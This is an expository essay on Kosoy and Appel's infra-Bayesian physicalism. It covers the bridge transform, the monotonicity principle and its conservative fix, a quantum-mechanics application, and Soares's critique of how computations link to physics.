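Let G be the agent's own program, and let G(h) be the action it takes after a history h of actions and observations. The set R includes programs that compute G(h) for every h, so each table in Γ lists what the agent would do in every situation. The agent has lived through a history if, at each earlier step, all the tables in α give the same output for G and that output matches the action in the history. This definition doesn't need a bridge rule to locate the agent's body. A world may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. Hypotheses on which the agent probably exists have more influence over its choices, because its policy makes little difference under the others.

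To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the contributions in the transform whose weight falls entirely on pairs (y, α) compatible with π. It calculates the highest expected loss among them and prefers the policy with the lowest result. Suppose the agent is choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and its loss is the number of dollars by which it falls short of ten. If the agent leaves its own output open, the contributions for "take the ten" have an expected loss of 0 and those for "take the five" have an expected loss of at most 5, so it takes the ten. It never divides by the probability of its own action, so it avoids the 0/0 that other agents ran into.

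Here too, the agent needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose its hypothesis implied with certainty that it takes the five. The only contribution in the transform consistent with "take the ten" would then be the one whose weights are all zero. That contribution has an expected loss of zero, the best possible score, however little the ten-dollar note pays. Kosoy calls such an outcome "Nirvana". As in the rule of playing chicken with the universe, an action that the agent has ruled out becomes attractive. To compare its options by their real consequences, an agent must therefore be uncertain about its own future behaviour.

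Kosoy and Appel consider two ways to define which pairs are compatible with a policy. The simpler one requires the table to match π after every possible history, as an updateless theory would. They prefer a "fair" definition, which requires a match only after histories that the agent has really lived through, in the sense given above, and that fit what its computer reports. Under the simpler definition, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself created with fake memories. Kosoy and Appel object that an agent can't learn anything if it can't trust its own memory. They call the fair definition tentative because they have proved little to support it.

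In Newcomb's problem, the agent's hypothesis links the contents of the box to G's output, so choosing a policy changes both. For this reason, Ogren describes these agents as using functional decision theory. The link is a joint belief about outputs and boxes, whereas in functional decision theory it would be an arrow from a logical node.

Kosoy and Appel also check that the theory gives familiar answers when an agent is separate from its environment. They translate ordinary hypotheses with this separation into physicalist ones and prove that each policy receives the same loss as before, provided the agent's computer doesn't simulate the agent. If it does, a physicalist agent should expect to experience the simulations as well, and the two ways of calculating the loss can give different results.

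### Why losses depend on computations

Defining the agent's loss on physical states is a problem because Φ changes from one hypothesis to another. An agent built to make paperclips may discover that the best theory of the world describes quantum fields and has no term for paperclips. A rule for translating fields into paperclips would be another bridge rule, with the same drawbacks as before.

Every hypothesis uses the same Γ, so Kosoy and Appel define the loss L on pairs (y, α), which specify the results of programs and what the physical facts determine about them. For a selfish agent, the relevant program is its own, and the loss depends on which histories the agent lives through. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant programs simulate the theory of physics that defines "diamond", and a possible history counts as real if the world runs the simulation of it. Their most detailed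 example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a simple grid world where gliders are small moving patterns.

On this view, an agent cares about physical events, such as the parity machine's turn, only because they affect which computations the world runs. Kosoy notes that two exact copies of a computation also count only once, unless they belong to some larger computation. This is hard to accept if the computations are people, since rescuing two people in exactly the same state would be worth no more than rescuing one.

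### Why more computation can never be worse

The transform can imply that the world must run a program, but never that it doesn't. If we shrink one of the sets α in any contribution in the transform, keeping the correct table inside, the altered contribution is also in the transform. Applying a function s now deletes at least as much weight as before, so what remains is no larger than a contribution already in Θ. It is therefore in Θ too, and the altered contribution passes both conditions. As a result, the agent must always allow that the world runs more computations than the agent can see. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal some new computation.

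Combined with worst-case reasoning, it means that some preferences can't guide any choice. Suppose an agent has a loss of 1 if the world computes a certain digit and 0 otherwise. Under any policy, the worst case is that the world computes the digit somewhere the agent doesn't see, so every policy has a worst-case loss of 1. In general, the agent behaves as if running more computations could never increase its loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

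Kosoy has explained it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write L(none), L(red), L(green) and L(both) for the losses when the world runs neither experience, one of them, or both. The principle then requires

L(none) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(none) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

The agent can't prefer having no experiences to being in the red room, even if the red room is a torture chamber. Adding the red room to a life that already includes the green one can't make things worse either. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and extra copies never do harm. Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss function for such an agent in which only the best-off copy matters. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

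Most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, which conflicts with the principle. Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel list several replies, roughly in order of plausibility. People may not be perfect physicalists, because they evolved without needing to be. The formalism may have a flaw. An agent that can't rule out an afterlife might also rank death above the worst outcome, because it is never certain that death is the end. Finally, we could accept the principle and change our values to fit.

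The reply about the afterlife could produce some of the right choices, but for the wrong reason, since people can prefer death to years of torture without expecting an afterlife. Kosoy and Appel also argue that the restriction might matter little in practice, because an agent would seldom have to choose between a terrible world and no world. That is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants to build such an agent, but the theory would still fail as an account of what people value.

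### Removing the restriction

Ogren's post presents the *conservative* bridge transform, which Kosoy devised, and renames the original the *liberal* bridge transform. The conservative version assumes that the world doesn't run a program unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. It starts with the contributions in Br(Θ) and keeps only the maximal ones, roughly those where no more weight can move to a larger set α. It then adds the results of applying each function s to these and deleting weight outside α, together with all mixtures, limits and lowered versions.

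If the robot always turns left and the agent leaves the digit open, the maximal contributions put all their weight on α = {even, odd}, so the conservative transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. The liberal transform left this open. If the robot has a 1 per cent error rate, every contribution that adds up to 1 gives a probability of exactly 0.02 that the program isn't run under the conservative transform, instead of at most 0.02. An agent can consistently want the world not to run something, so the monotonicity principle no longer applies.

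Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 but hesitated because the transform would lose an attractive property. Under the liberal transform, an agent that narrows its hypothesis only ever narrows its conclusions about what the world runs. Ogren gives a small counterexample for the conservative transform, restated here with the robot that always turns left. While the agent leaves the digit open, it concludes that the world doesn't run the parity program. When it learns that the digit is even, it concludes that the world does, so learning a fact about pi reverses its conclusion about a robot that hasn't changed. Under the liberal transform, the agent moves from "perhaps" to "yes", which is at least consistent.

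Even so, the exchange seems worthwhile. A theory of value that can't represent a fate worse than death leaves out something most people believe. The reversal, by contrast, happens only because certainty about a program's result already counts as the world running that program, a flaw both transforms share. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still captures something true about learning. An agent can learn that the world runs some program but can never become confident that it doesn't, which limits what can be proved about the agent's performance.

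### An application to quantum mechanics

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies the liberal transform to a toy agent that has a policy and a memory tape and makes measurements on a quantum system. The agent and the system evolve together, without the collapse into a single outcome that each observation causes on the Copenhagen interpretation. The agent leaves its own policy open. For each policy, it uses the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for the probabilities of measurement outcomes, for each measurement separately, but assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated. The bridge transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which versions of itself exist, each with a different record on its tape.

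Since the liberal transform can never rule out a computation, the highest probability that some version exists is always 1. The essay therefore studies the highest probability that a version does *not* exist. It gives a counterexample showing that this doesn't always match the Copenhagen figure exactly, but it proves bounds relating the two. The highest probability that nobody makes an observation is close to 1 if the observation is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely.

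Kosoy had expected the theory to show that the many-worlds interpretation is false and that agents don't split into copies in ordinary conditions. But the claim that at most one version of the agent exists is false in general, though it may hold in the limit as the number of possible actions grows. The essay therefore treats the theory as a form of many-worlds in which sets of branches have meaningful probabilities. The result is a useful test of the bridge transform, which produces roughly the right statistics even though its definition wasn't designed for quantum mechanics. However, the essay assumes the Born rule, so the theory doesn't explain where those statistics come from.

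### Explaining the link or assuming it

In an online exchange with Kosoy in 2022, Nate Soares, a co-author of functional decision theory, called infra-Bayesian physicalism a plausible guess but not yet a solution. He granted that it gives consistent answers, but he wanted a way to reach it from his own puzzlement about when a physical process reflects a logical procedure. For example, he asked whether logic or physics comes first, and whether he switches to a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. He thought a good theory would analyse such questions and show where the confusion lay. Infra-Bayesian physicalism seemed to him to require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

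Kosoy replied that she judges philosophical claims by other standards. She asks whether we can build an elegant, coherent mathematical theory around a claim, whether the theory meets reasonable requirements and fits with other theories we trust, and whether we can show that any requirements it fails are impossible to meet. She agreed that explaining why people have certain intuitions can provide evidence. But those explanations also depend on messy details of human psychology, which differ from person to person.

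Soares's complaint is too strong if it concerns Γ alone. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics needs a set of possibilities, just as a gambler needs a list of the ways a die can land, and using such a set doesn't commit anyone to the existence of a second realm. Kosoy and Appel go further by making value depend on computations. Kosoy has since openly accepted that commitment by renaming the theory Formal Computational Realism. She says the theory can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless until we combine it with beliefs about computable mathematics.

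The complaint is more convincing when applied to the link between computations and physics. If the agent's hypothesis pairs "even" with "left" and "odd" with "right", the transform implies that the world runs the parity program. But it takes those pairs as given, and leaves unexplained what makes it true that the turn follows the digit. Soares's question about alcohol has the same form. Whether a drunk person still runs the same program depends on whether their behaviour still determines the program's outputs, and the agent must already have a hypothesis about that.

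Kosoy and Appel can answer that the agent learns the pairs. It starts with a prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. After the agent has watched the machine at a thousand positions, the hypothesis "the turn follows the parity of the digit" should do much better than one that lists a thousand unconnected turns. This would explain how an agent comes to believe that the robot tracks pi and the toy car doesn't, without relying on what the builders intended. It would not explain what the agent has learned if another simple function fits just as well.

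Nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent would learn in this way, and Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy has sketched one in which the agent first runs experiments on its own computer and then writes a program to control its behaviour. She expects computable mathematics to be easier to learn than physics, because a wrong move in the physical world may be irreversible, whereas an agent with enough computing power can usually rerun a calculation. She also argues that such an agent would stop paying in Nesov's counterfactual mugging if Omega kept using the same digit of pi, but would continue if Omega used a new digit each time. The term "new digit" still needs a precise definition, and the sketch sets a standard for learning without showing that any agent meets it.
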